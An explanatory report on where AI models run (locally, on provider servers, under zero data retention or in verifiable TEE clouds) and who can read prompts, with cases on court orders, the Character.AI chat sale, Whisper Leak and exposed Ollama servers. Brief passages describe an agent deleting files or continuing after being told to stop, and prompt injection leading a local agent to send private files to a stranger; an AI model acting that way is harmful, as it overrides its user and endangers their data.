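# Running AI on personal devices or on provider servers: the privacy and safety arguments

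## Where can an AI model run, and who can then read the prompt?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude normally runs in a data centre. The user's text travels over the internet to servers that a company controls, a model on those servers computes an answer, and the answer travels back. Other models can run on a phone, a laptop or a home server, so the text never has to reach a company. Where the model runs largely determines who can read the user's text, and affects who can intervene when somebody uses the model to cause harm.

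Privacy advocates therefore tend to favour the user's own hardware, while people concerned about misuse tend to want capable models to stay on the provider's servers. Several companies now offer or are testing cloud services that aim to satisfy both groups by letting outsiders check that the operator cannot read what users send. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced on November 25, 2026 that it was testing such a service with a few business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*).

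### Weights, inference and prompts

The models behind these services are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science published in February 2026 by more than 100 experts, training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

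A model's weights are stored as files, which are easy to copy. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model or change it by training it further.

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. It needs far less computing power than training, so a laptop can run a model it could not have trained. The input, called the prompt, is everything the user sends to the model, including attached files. Prompts can also come from an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as browsing or running code with limited human oversight. An agent working through someone's mailbox may put more private material into its prompts than the person would type.

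An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and gives people access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, treats openness as a spectrum, since a developer may publish the code for running a model but withhold the weights, or share the weights under a restrictive licence. Many hosting companies run open-weight models on their own servers, so using one does not necessarily mean running it locally.

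### One request, four arrangements

Suppose a person receives a PDF of their blood test results, showing their name, date of birth and several values, one marked as high. They attach the PDF to a chat and ask what the high value might mean and whether it can wait until their next appointment. The question and the PDF are the prompt.

Local inference means running a model on hardware the user controls. The person first downloads an open-weight model and a program to run it. The program reads the PDF, loads the weights into the laptop's memory and computes the answer on the laptop's chips, all of which works with the network switched off. The conversation stays wherever the program saved it, and the person can delete it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical description of the company's cloud system, explains why on-device processing protects privacy: users control their devices, researchers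 can inspect the hardware and software, Apple retains no privileged access, and data spread over many devices offers no central point of attack. Someone who knows the laptop's password or has planted malware on it can still read the conversation, and a program that searches the web sends its search terms to an outside service.

The model's developer learns nothing about the request and cannot interfere with it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, noted in 2024 that developers who release weights cannot withdraw access or moderate use. A download site can remove the files, but people who already have them can pass them on. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that works without a central server.

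In centralized hosting, the provider keeps the model's weights on servers it controls, and users send requests to those servers. If a prompt contains a blood test, encryption protects it on the way there, so the owner of a café's Wi-Fi network cannot read it. The provider's servers then decrypt it, because the model needs readable input. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, describes them as expensive and esoteric. An ordinary AI service therefore cannot offer the end-to-end encryption that prevents the operator of a messaging service from reading messages.

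While the prompt is readable, the provider can run a safety classifier on it, a model that labels prompts or outputs as likely harmful or not. Classifiers are one part of misuse monitoring, in which automated systems or people check how the model is used to find harmful activity. The provider may also store the text. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of business requests through its API for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if protecting its services or other people reasonably calls for it. These logs may contain prompts and answers. Faisal notes that consumers' ChatGPT conversations are used for training unless the user opts out, whereas business data is not. If the person had asked for help with a poison instead of a blood test, the provider could have blocked the answer and closed the account. The provider can also withdraw a model from everyone at once.

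Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contractual promise not to keep prompts and outputs after a request is answered, subject to stated exceptions. At OpenAI only approved business customers get it, so the person in the example would benefit indirectly, for instance by using the app of a clinic that has such a contract. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that OpenAI's staff cannot review the content, except for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. The servers still process the blood test in readable form, and automated checks still examine each request by itself. Afterwards the provider no longer has the text, although the clinic may well keep a copy.

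The patient has no practical way to test that promise. Apple points out that outside researchers generally cannot verify a cloud service's claim not to log certain data, and that a new version of the software may start logging it by accident.

A verifiable cloud is a hosted AI service that lets outsiders check its claim that the operator cannot read prompts. It usually relies on trusted execution environments and remote attestation. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer, designed so that the machine's owner and administrators cannot read its memory. Remote attestation lets a user's device check, before sending data, a hardware-signed statement of which software the server is running.

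In Apple's version, the person's phone compares that statement with a transparency log, a public record of approved software versions that can be added to but not altered. If the two match, the phone encrypts the question and the PDF so that only the checked machines can decrypt them. The model runs on those machines, and the software deletes the request after returning the answer. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a similar process for the smaller providers Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, which advertise their use of TEEs. Meta has also built a private chat feature on TEEs, according to *The Day the Provider*, an analysis from May 2026.

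The user of a verifiable cloud still has to trust someone, above all the company that makes and secures the chip. The operator still holds the weights and can switch the model off, but what else it can do depends on the design. Apple, for example, leaves users' identities out of requests and sends the requests through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address. An operator that cannot tell who sent a prompt has difficulty banning the sender.

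| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read the prompt during processing | What remains afterwards | Who can stop misuse or withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local inference | The user, who has a copy | The user, and anyone else with access to the device | Whatever the user's software saves on the device | Only the user; the developer cannot recall copies |
| Ordinary centralized hosting | The provider | The provider's systems, and staff with sufficient access | Saved chats and logs, for a period the provider sets or the law requires | The provider, which can block requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model |
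| Hosting under ZDR | The provider | The provider's systems; the contract bars staff from reviewing content | Nothing at the provider, apart from the exceptions; the customer may keep a copy | The provider, with no stored prompts to examine; the business customer, for its own users |
| Verifiable cloud | The operator of the service | By design, only the attested software inside the TEE | By design, nothing the operator can read; the user's device may keep a copy | The operator can withdraw the model; blocking and banning depend on automated checks and on whether requests carry an identity |

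Actual products combine these arrangements. Phala, for example, uses TEEs to give evidence that it follows its own ZDR policy, as Miller explains. OpenAI's plan for businesses pairs TEE-based inference with a form of ZDR in which automated safety checks continue. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced a different combination in September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, the data stays in the customer's cloud account under the customer's encryption keys, and alerts from automated monitoring go to the customer.

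### Privacy from whom?

A person who wants the blood test to stay private may have quite different readers in mind.

- The provider, as a company, may use conversations for training or analysis. Some users object to this even if no human being ever looks at the text.
- The provider's staff and contractors may open a conversation while reviewing suspected abuse or repairing a fault. During an outage, Apple notes, administrators can generally use highly privileged access, and one of them could copy sensitive data by mistake.
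- Other companies may handle the prompt on its way. A reseller may stand between the user and the provider, and a search tool or other connected service applies its own retention rules to whatever it receives.
- Criminals may break in. Ransomware groups routinely try to steal administrators' credentials, because those open the way to many users' data at once.
- The state may demand records through the police or the courts. A court can also order disclosure to a private opponent: in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

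The four arrangements differ in how well they protect against these readers. Zero data retention (ZDR) leaves little for an intruder or a court to obtain later, but it does not stop someone who has compromised the server from reading the prompt as it arrives. Local inference keeps the prompt from the provider and its staff, but it does not protect against police who seize the laptop and can unlock it.

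### What do providers want to prevent?

Misuse by users is the most familiar danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists criminal activity, manipulation, cyberattacks and the development of biological or chemical weapons. A single request may look innocent, and OpenAI argues that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions, such as when someone repeatedly probes the safeguards, spreads the work over several accounts or passes it off as routine research.

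An AI agent can cause harm even when its user has no bad intentions. It might delete files without authorization, or carry on after the user has told it to stop. In such cases the user may be the victim, and may be glad that someone was monitoring the agent.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run it without the provider's monitoring and train it to stop refusing requests. Preventing such theft mostly means securing servers, which doesn't require anyone to read prompts. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) may help, since hardware that hides prompts from an intruder can also hide weights.

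### The two positions and their conflict

Moxie Marlinspike, who built the messaging app Signal, argues that people confide in chatbots because the conversations feel private, yet those conversations end up in a large store of data for training and analysis. In *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, Constantin (2026) reports his description of misuse monitoring, in which companies score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst to human reviewers. Critics like him want systems in which the company is unable to read the text, because a promise of restraint can be undone by a policy change, a break-in or a court order. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a 2025 blog post, treats local computation as the baseline for AI in private chats. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, an essay from May 2026, observes that surveillance can do harm even when nobody abuses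 the data, since a person who does not feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may not ask. Marlinspike wants the labs to monitor their models for bad tendencies instead of monitoring users. He does not insist on local hardware, and he runs Confer, a hosted chat service whose conversations he says only the user can read.

The case for provider control rests on the harm a capable model could do if misused. A provider that keeps the weights can look for harmful use, ban the account behind it, repair a faulty safeguard for every user at once, and withdraw the model if necessary. A provider that publishes the weights permanently loses these powers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, issued in August 2026, describes the risks of released weights as spreading internationally and irreversibly, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. People who favor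 provider control can accept that most conversations are harmless and that reading them intrudes on privacy, but they argue that a few users could do very serious damage to people who had no say in how the model ran.

These positions conflict over access to content. A question about the lethal dose of a drug may come from a nurse, a novelist or a poisoner, and the provider can tell them apart, if at all, only by examining the rest of what they wrote. Finding a pattern across a month of requests requires keeping those requests or a record drawn from them. Privacy advocates want to remove this ability to read and store requests, because a tool that can open a suspect's conversation can also open a patient's. Businesses face the same conflict in their contracts. OpenAI acknowledges that providers' demands to retain data for safety monitoring conflict with many organisations' security obligations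 and their commitments to the people they serve.

In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, disputes the assumption that safety requires broad visibility into user data and argues that encryption, TEEs and attestation can improve safety and privacy together. This would require software running where no employee can look to detect the misuse that providers now rely partly on human reviewers to confirm.

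## What can happen to a prompt once a provider receives it?

Most of the incidents that privacy advocates cite arose because companies, courts or creditors had a use for conversations that the companies held under terms their users had accepted, not because someone broke in. Running the AI locally would have prevented some of these exposures completely but made little difference to others.

### What consumer terms allow

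OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the same default applies to its coding agent, Codex, when someone uses it through a personal account. Opting out does not stop a provider from storing the text, as *The 42-State Attorneys General Investigation into OpenAI* (2026), a guide for programmers, points out about OpenAI's API. Consumer chats are usually stored much longer than the API's 30-day logs, because people want to return to them. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a conversation stayed in the user's account until the user deleted it, and OpenAI then removed it from its systems within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep it.

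Until August 2025, Anthropic deleted consumer chats from its back-end systems within about 30 days of the user deleting them, and did not train on them by default. Under new terms introduced that month, it asked users of its free and paid consumer plans to choose whether to allow training on their chats, with the setting already on. Anthropic could keep new and resumed chats for up to five years if users left it on, but the 30-day period still applied if they turned it off. Anthropic has since made 30-day retention compulsory for its strongest models.

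Google said in its 2025 privacy notice for the Gemini app that human reviewers, some of them working for outside companies, read a sample of conversations to help improve the service. Google disconnected those conversations from the user's account and kept them for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals. It advised people not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

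These terms apply to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom probably haven't read them. Someone who asked Gemini about a blood test in 2025 could delete the chat the same evening and still have a reviewer read it a year later. With local inference, no provider receives the text, so no company can train on it or review it.

### The dispute over Codex drafts

In September 2026 a group of mathematicians began asking publicly whether an AI company's training data could help it compete with its own customers. On September 8 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. The problem is whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit, and OpenAI's model proved that they can.

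Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems, using Claude and Codex. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster's account of a conversation with OpenAI employees. He asked whether the model had trained on, or had access to, the Codex sessions where the pair had been putting all their drafts. They told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, by his account, got no answer.

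An agent that looks up a draft opens a stored file while it is working on the proof, and the provider's access records might show this. Training on a draft happens earlier and changes the model's weights slightly, and nobody can then point to where in the model that draft ended up. De-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details, does not help much because it may hide who had an idea about fluids but leaves the idea in the text.

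*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes passages from OpenAI's first public reply. The company said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that they had accessed no specific user data. It added that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later OpenAI went further, telling the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training.

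On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) asked about all the work before those two months, and how OpenAI could now be categorical about something it had been unable to rule out. The two months include the pair's breakthrough, which Willison dates to August 15, but not most of the year they spent developing their approach.

There is no public evidence that the drafts helped OpenAI. Buckmaster says that he does not know whether OpenAI used them and that he is not accusing anyone. OpenAI says that the proofs differ significantly and that the two groups proved different results for the Euler equations, a simpler description of fluids. A rumour could also explain the timing. OpenAI began on September 1, after hearing that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and its agents reached their proof about 88 hours later. The rumour could have reached OpenAI even if Buckmaster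 and Alpöge had never used Codex, and Willison suggests that merely knowing a solution exists may now be enough for a company to spend millions of dollars looking for one.

Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, had already put similar questions to OpenAI in August. The company had just announced that its Astra model had constructed the first known non-sofic group, a type of algebraic object that Thom studies. He and a colleague had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom asked two OpenAI researchers whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. One of the researchers, Mark Sellke, sent a one-line reply saying that this had not happened.

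After reading OpenAI's more careful wording about Navier–Stokes, Thom called that answer unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. He was also surprised that Astra had taken the same route as he had, since most researchers favoured another. He had switched off training on June 29, but the setting did not cover his earlier chats, and users cannot audit it. Thom has not claimed to have proof. OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts by September 10.

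Only four researchers have a known personal stake in these disputes, but the practice behind them is far more common. According to *your data never left your computer* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the company uses feedback and de-identified data from users to improve ChatGPT and Codex, and that every company with a large language model does the same. Willison wonders what this means for someone who discusses a company's plans with ChatGPT if a competitor later asks a newer model what that company might do next.

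If the mathematicians had used only local models, OpenAI would not have had their drafts to train on or needed to explain itself. But they would have given up the hosted models they had chosen for the work. A business account would have excluded their text from training by default, though they would still have had to trust OpenAI to do this.

### Courts and prosecutors

A provider can be made to hand over conversations it keeps, and a court can stop it from deleting them. On May 13, 2025, in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and feared that deletion would destroy the evidence.

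The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. Hundreds of millions of people outside the lawsuit could not have their chats erased. Deleting a conversation still removed it from the user's screen, but OpenAI had to keep a copy in a separate store. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, as were API customers with ZDR, whose text OpenAI had never stored.

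OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, and said only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. Data already preserved remained available for the case.

By then the publishers also wanted to read some of the conversations. They had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later offered to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant chats, arguing that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the dispute. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample, and Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

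The judges considered privacy and concluded that users had enough protection from the combination of the sample's size, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting who could see the logs. Stein also distinguished the logs from secretly recorded telephone calls, because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. OpenAI pointed out that each log was a complete conversation. A long conversation may identify its author through a combination of details, such as an employer, a rare illness and a child's school, even after software has removed the name. Nobody has reported this happening with the 20 million logs.

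Local inference would have protected users from both orders, since OpenAI would have had no conversations to preserve or produce. It would have done less for Bradley Heppner, a financier whom federal prosecutors in New York charged with fraud. After learning that he was under investigation, Heppner used Claude to work out possible defences, without instruction from his lawyers, and later shared the results with them. FBI agents who searched his home seized devices containing about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges.

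Heppner's lawyers argued that prosecutors should not see the documents. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against them on February 10, 2026, and explained his reasons in writing a week later. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff wrote that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality from a service whose privacy policy allowed Anthropic to collect his prompts, train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit did not apply either, because Heppner had not acted at his lawyers' direction.

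The government found these documents on Heppner's own devices and did not need Anthropic's help. A local model would have left the same kind of files there. It would have removed one of Rakoff's reasons, which was based on Anthropic's privacy policy, but a local model is not a lawyer either. Disk encryption or deleting the prompts might have protected Heppner better than changing models, although deleting evidence during an investigation can be a crime.

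Other courts may not follow Rakoff. Also on February 10, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over material about the use of ChatGPT in the case. He regarded the chatbot as a tool, so typing into it did not disclose one's thoughts to an opponent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued since June 2025 that conversations with an AI should have legal protection like that for conversations with a doctor or a lawyer. Such a rule would help users in court wherever the model ran, but it would not limit what a provider did with the text for its own purposes.

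### When the provider goes bankrupt

If a provider is sold, its users may have to trust the buyer with their prompts. Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, some of which presented themselves as therapists or physicians. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026 and set out to sell its assets, including the stored conversations.

Character.AI users had reason to believe that their chats would not be sold in the company's bankruptcy. The company's privacy policy said that it did not sell personal information for money. A court filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy office, quotes a broader assurance that the chatbot gave when asked whether conversations were private: "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026)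 reports that the same office called the written policy "ambiguous" because parts of it suggested that the company could sell at least some chats. The company maintained that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

On November 14, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm formed the day before. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge allowed the bid to open the auction only if the company named the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

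The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia filed an objection on November 23 to the planned sale of Character.AI users' chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some chats were sexually explicit, and others dealt with self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Each was linked to the user's profile and to metadata such as an internet address. A buyer would also receive the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged.

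The main objection was that, under the proposed contract, the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could have passed the chats on to another owner without telling users or the court. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, likewise found no restrictions in the agreement on use or transfer after the sale. The attorneys general argued that bankruptcy does not free a company from privacy law, including the federal rule requiring a parent's verified permission to share personal information about children under 13. They asked the court to reject the terms and, at the least, to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any deal.

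The court also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale involving user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general that appears in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The judge had declined to require an ombudsman when the US Trustee and a group of states first asked in October.

Smirks and Pangs won the platform anyway, with a bid of more than $32 million. The buyer will receive adults' data, but the company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it will not receive accounts belonging to people under 18 or the data associated with them. Character.AI rejects the description of the deal as a sale to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep the service running, needs the data so that users can still open their accounts, characters and old chats, and is committed to the existing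 privacy standards. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete it around December 31.

Excluding minors met one of the states' main demands, but it may not cover every child, because a child who gave a false date of birth would probably count as an adult. For adults, much depends on whether the court makes the buyer's commitment an enforceable condition. Character.AI's explanation is also somewhat persuasive, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversation with a favourite character.

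Local inference would have prevented this exposure, because the prompts would have stayed on 21 million separate devices, where the bankrupt company could not have sold them. Zero data retention (ZDR) would also have left little to sell, but it does not suit a service whose users expect the characters to remember them. A short retention period might have been a compromise.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

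People without access to the provider's servers can also learn something about a prompt. Chatbots usually send their answers in small pieces as the model produces them. Encryption hides the words, but anyone watching the connection can still see the size and timing of each piece. That could be an internet provider, a government with access to the network, or someone on the same Wi-Fi.

In November 2025, Jonathan Bar Or and Geoff McDonald of Microsoft published Whisper Leak, a test of how much these patterns reveal. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and mixed them with more than 11,000 unrelated questions from Quora. They sent the questions to hosted models, recorded the encrypted replies, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone.

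For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many of the target conversations they find with how often their alarms are correct. High scores in a balanced test can be misleading, because real surveillance would involve looking for a few conversations among many. The researchers therefore also estimated the results if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the chosen topic. Against many of the models, an eavesdropper could still find between 5% and 50% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

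This would be enough to put someone at risk in a country where the police look for people asking about protest or banned books. But the attack does not reveal the prompt itself, and the eavesdropper has to choose a topic in advance and train a classifier for it. The experiment used a single topic and questions asked on their own, so its results may not carry over to long conversations that change subject. However, the attack improved with more training data, which a patient eavesdropper could also collect.

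Microsoft told the affected providers before publishing. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of the reply, which hides the piece's true size, and Mistral introduced a similar measure. Microsoft judged that the change to Azure weakened the attack enough that it was no longer a practical risk. Providers can also send several pieces together or wait until the whole answer is ready, but both make the chatbot feel slower.

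The study showed what an eavesdropper could learn, but it did not report any real users whose topics had leaked this way. Local inference prevents the attack because the answer never crosses a network. A ZDR contract does not protect against it, because the eavesdropper records the traffic on its way to the user and does not need the provider's logs.

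## How much privacy does local inference give, and how much capability does it cost?

The main argument for local inference is that a provider cannot hand over, lose or train on a conversation it never received. Supporters also argue that people think more freely when nobody is watching, and that no company can change or switch off a model on someone else's computer. But users have to look after their own security, and the models they run are usually weaker than the best hosted ones.

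### The arguments for keeping the model at home

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, considers local models generally the most private way to use AI. Its August 2026 guide, *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, says that police can often use a subpoena or search warrant to get what an AI company stores, and that stored data may also leak in a breach. Privacy International, a London charity, expects AI companies, which are still looking for ways to make money, to exploit personal data as earlier internet companies did. Its 2025 *Guide to using an AI chatbot that runs locally* shows readers how to install Jan, a free program that runs models offline. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which works to protect journalists, points readers to two similar programs, LM Studio and GPT4All.

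The court orders against OpenAI and the sale of Character.AI support this argument. But local inference withholds data only from the company that would otherwise have run the model. If someone shows their blood test to a local model, the laboratory still has the results, and their email provider may too if the results were emailed.

Users of a local model also don't have to take a company's word for what happens to their text; they can turn off the Wi-Fi and see that the model still works. EFF found that hosted chatbots kept conversations even in their "temporary" modes, for 72 hours on Google's Gemini and 30 days on ChatGPT and Claude.

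Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, said in an early 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute that Signal publishes its code because people who depend on the app in life-or-death situations should not have to trust its marketing. Signal's face-blurring tool uses a small AI model that finds faces in photos without sending the photos anywhere. Whittaker accepts that an organisation may need to run an open-weight model on its own premises to keep data confidential, but she says large language models "aren't small enough to run on-device". She also thinks open-source AI does little to weaken the largest companies, because building and running these models still takes huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure.

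### Do people hold back when someone may be watching?

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, calls the freedom to read and think unobserved "intellectual privacy". WashU's *Intellectual privacy vital to life in the digital age* introduces his 2015 book, in which he argues that freedom of speech depends on this privacy because people need room to try out ideas, including bad or unpopular ones, before they are ready to defend them in public. People often use chatbots to try out ideas in this way, so Richards's argument seems to apply to chatbot conversations at least as well as to library records or web searches.

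There is some evidence that surveillance makes people hold back. The Conversation's *Freedom of thought is under threat* cites a 10% drop in Americans' searches for terms that might get them into trouble, such as "nuclear" and "organized crime", after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how extensively the US government was monitoring the internet. The drop was modest and concerned search engines and fear of the government, so it may not tell us much about people confiding in a company's chatbot.

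Studies of chatbot users find both worry about privacy and willingness to share sensitive information. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports women's views on using chatbots for sexual and reproductive health. Nine worried that the government could access sensitive conversations, including ones about abortion, but 15 felt comfortable or neutral about using the tools. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), some LGBTQ+ participants valued chatbots as a private place to talk before they had come out to anyone, while one man who otherwise liked chatbots would not discuss his gender or sexual orientation with them. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants told a chatbot more when it seemed to understand them, and most did nothing to protect their privacy.

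Studies of chatbot users will miss anyone who was too worried to use one. Even so, the more common problem seems to be that people confide in hosted chatbots as if nobody else could read the conversation. A local model would help them more by limiting what a leak could expose than by making them feel free to speak. The people most drawn to a chatbot for its apparent privacy may also have the most to lose from a leak, as the LGBTQ+ study notes about those who have not come out.

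### Can anyone take a local model away?

The blog post *Ensu by Ente* recommends Ensu, a chatbot that runs small models on a phone, because a hosted service can ban a user, change how its model answers or close down. Ente, which develops Ensu, also believes that AI is too important to leave to the largest technology companies. A local copy of a model stays the same until its owner replaces it, which matters to a researcher who needs repeatable results or a user who has grown attached to a model's manner.

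Local models can also help people with poor internet connections. In 2024, only 48% of people in rural areas used the internet, compared with 83% in towns and cities, according to the UN Development Programme's *Why the future of AI is also local* (2026). The agency gives the example of a field worker looking up guidance where the signal is poor. It expects a mixture of local and cloud systems, partly because large models remain difficult to run on small devices.

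This independence is limited because nearly everyone who runs a local model depends on a few companies to train it. SentinelLABS's 2026 investigation *Silent Brothers* found that Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three most common model families on the servers it surveyed. If those companies stopped publishing weights, existing copies would keep working but would gradually fall behind newer models.

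### What local inference leaves exposed

Malware, a thief, an abusive partner or the police, as in Bradley Heppner's case, may be able to read chats saved on the computer. If the computer backs up its files to an online service, the company running that service may also have a copy of the chats. Disk encryption, regular updates and deleting old chats help, but the user has to manage them, whereas a large provider employs a security team.

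The program that runs the model may also send out information, although the weights themselves cannot. PrivacyTools, a software directory, recommends tools that "do not phone home", meaning that they send no reports to their developer. Such a report might contain only a version number and crash details, but it could also include part of a prompt. Most people cannot check the code themselves, but they can use a firewall to block the program's internet access.

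Some features only look local. Microsoft's Copilot appears inside the desktop version of Word, but EFF says the processing probably happens on Microsoft's servers. Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini on Pixel phones handle some requests on the device and send more complicated ones to the cloud. EFF suggests turning off the internet connection to see whether a feature still works. This test is useful but incomplete, because a feature that works offline may still send some requests to a server when online. Even Jan can connect to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, and Privacy International warns that doing so cancels most of the benefit.

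Agents weaken the protection further. The search terms that a local model sends to a website may reveal as much as the original question. An agent that books travel or sorts email also needs access to calendars, contacts and payment details. An attacker can try to exploit that access through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. A local agent that follows them could send private files to a stranger even though no AI company ever saw the files.

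Whittaker's main concern is the threat that agents pose to encrypted messaging. Nolan (2025) reports her warning in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, and The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* explains her reasoning. Signal encrypts messages between two phones, but each phone has to decrypt them so its owner can read them. An agent with deep access to the operating system can read them there too, so encryption no longer keeps them between the two people. If the agent uses a hosted model, the messages may then go to the provider. A fully local agent avoids sending them to a provider, but it still gathers material from apps that used to be separate, so an attacker could get it all in one place. EFF wants device makers to keep system-level AI out of encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in.

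### How many home AI servers can strangers reach?

Ollama is a popular free program for running open-weight models. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Someone who wants to use their home server from a phone may change one setting so that Ollama accepts requests from other devices. Without further protection, this change can expose it to the whole internet.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, which scans the internet, looked for such servers over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries. When they published the results in January 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% were in China. Far fewer were reachable at any one time. The researchers saw 36% only once, and about 23,000 persistent servers accounted for most of the activity.

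Other counts differ widely. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the security company Cyera put the number at roughly 300,000 in May 2026. Censys' *Ollama Drama* describes a scan that identified 10,600 with high confidence, only 1,500 of which answered at least one of two test prompts. Totals depend on how long researchers look and what they accept as proof that a server is running Ollama, so none of these figures is definitive. They also don't show what share of Ollama's users have made this mistake, and many of the servers are not in people's homes. In SentinelLABS's broader classification, 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies and another 32% were on telecom and residential networks.

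A stranger who finds an open server can use its model at the owner's expense. This doesn't in itself expose the owner's private material, but tools connected to the model might. About 48% of the servers in the SentinelLABS study advertised that their models could call tools, such as programs that run code or fetch data. If an owner has connected the model to a folder of documents, an intruder may be able to get a summary of them just by asking.

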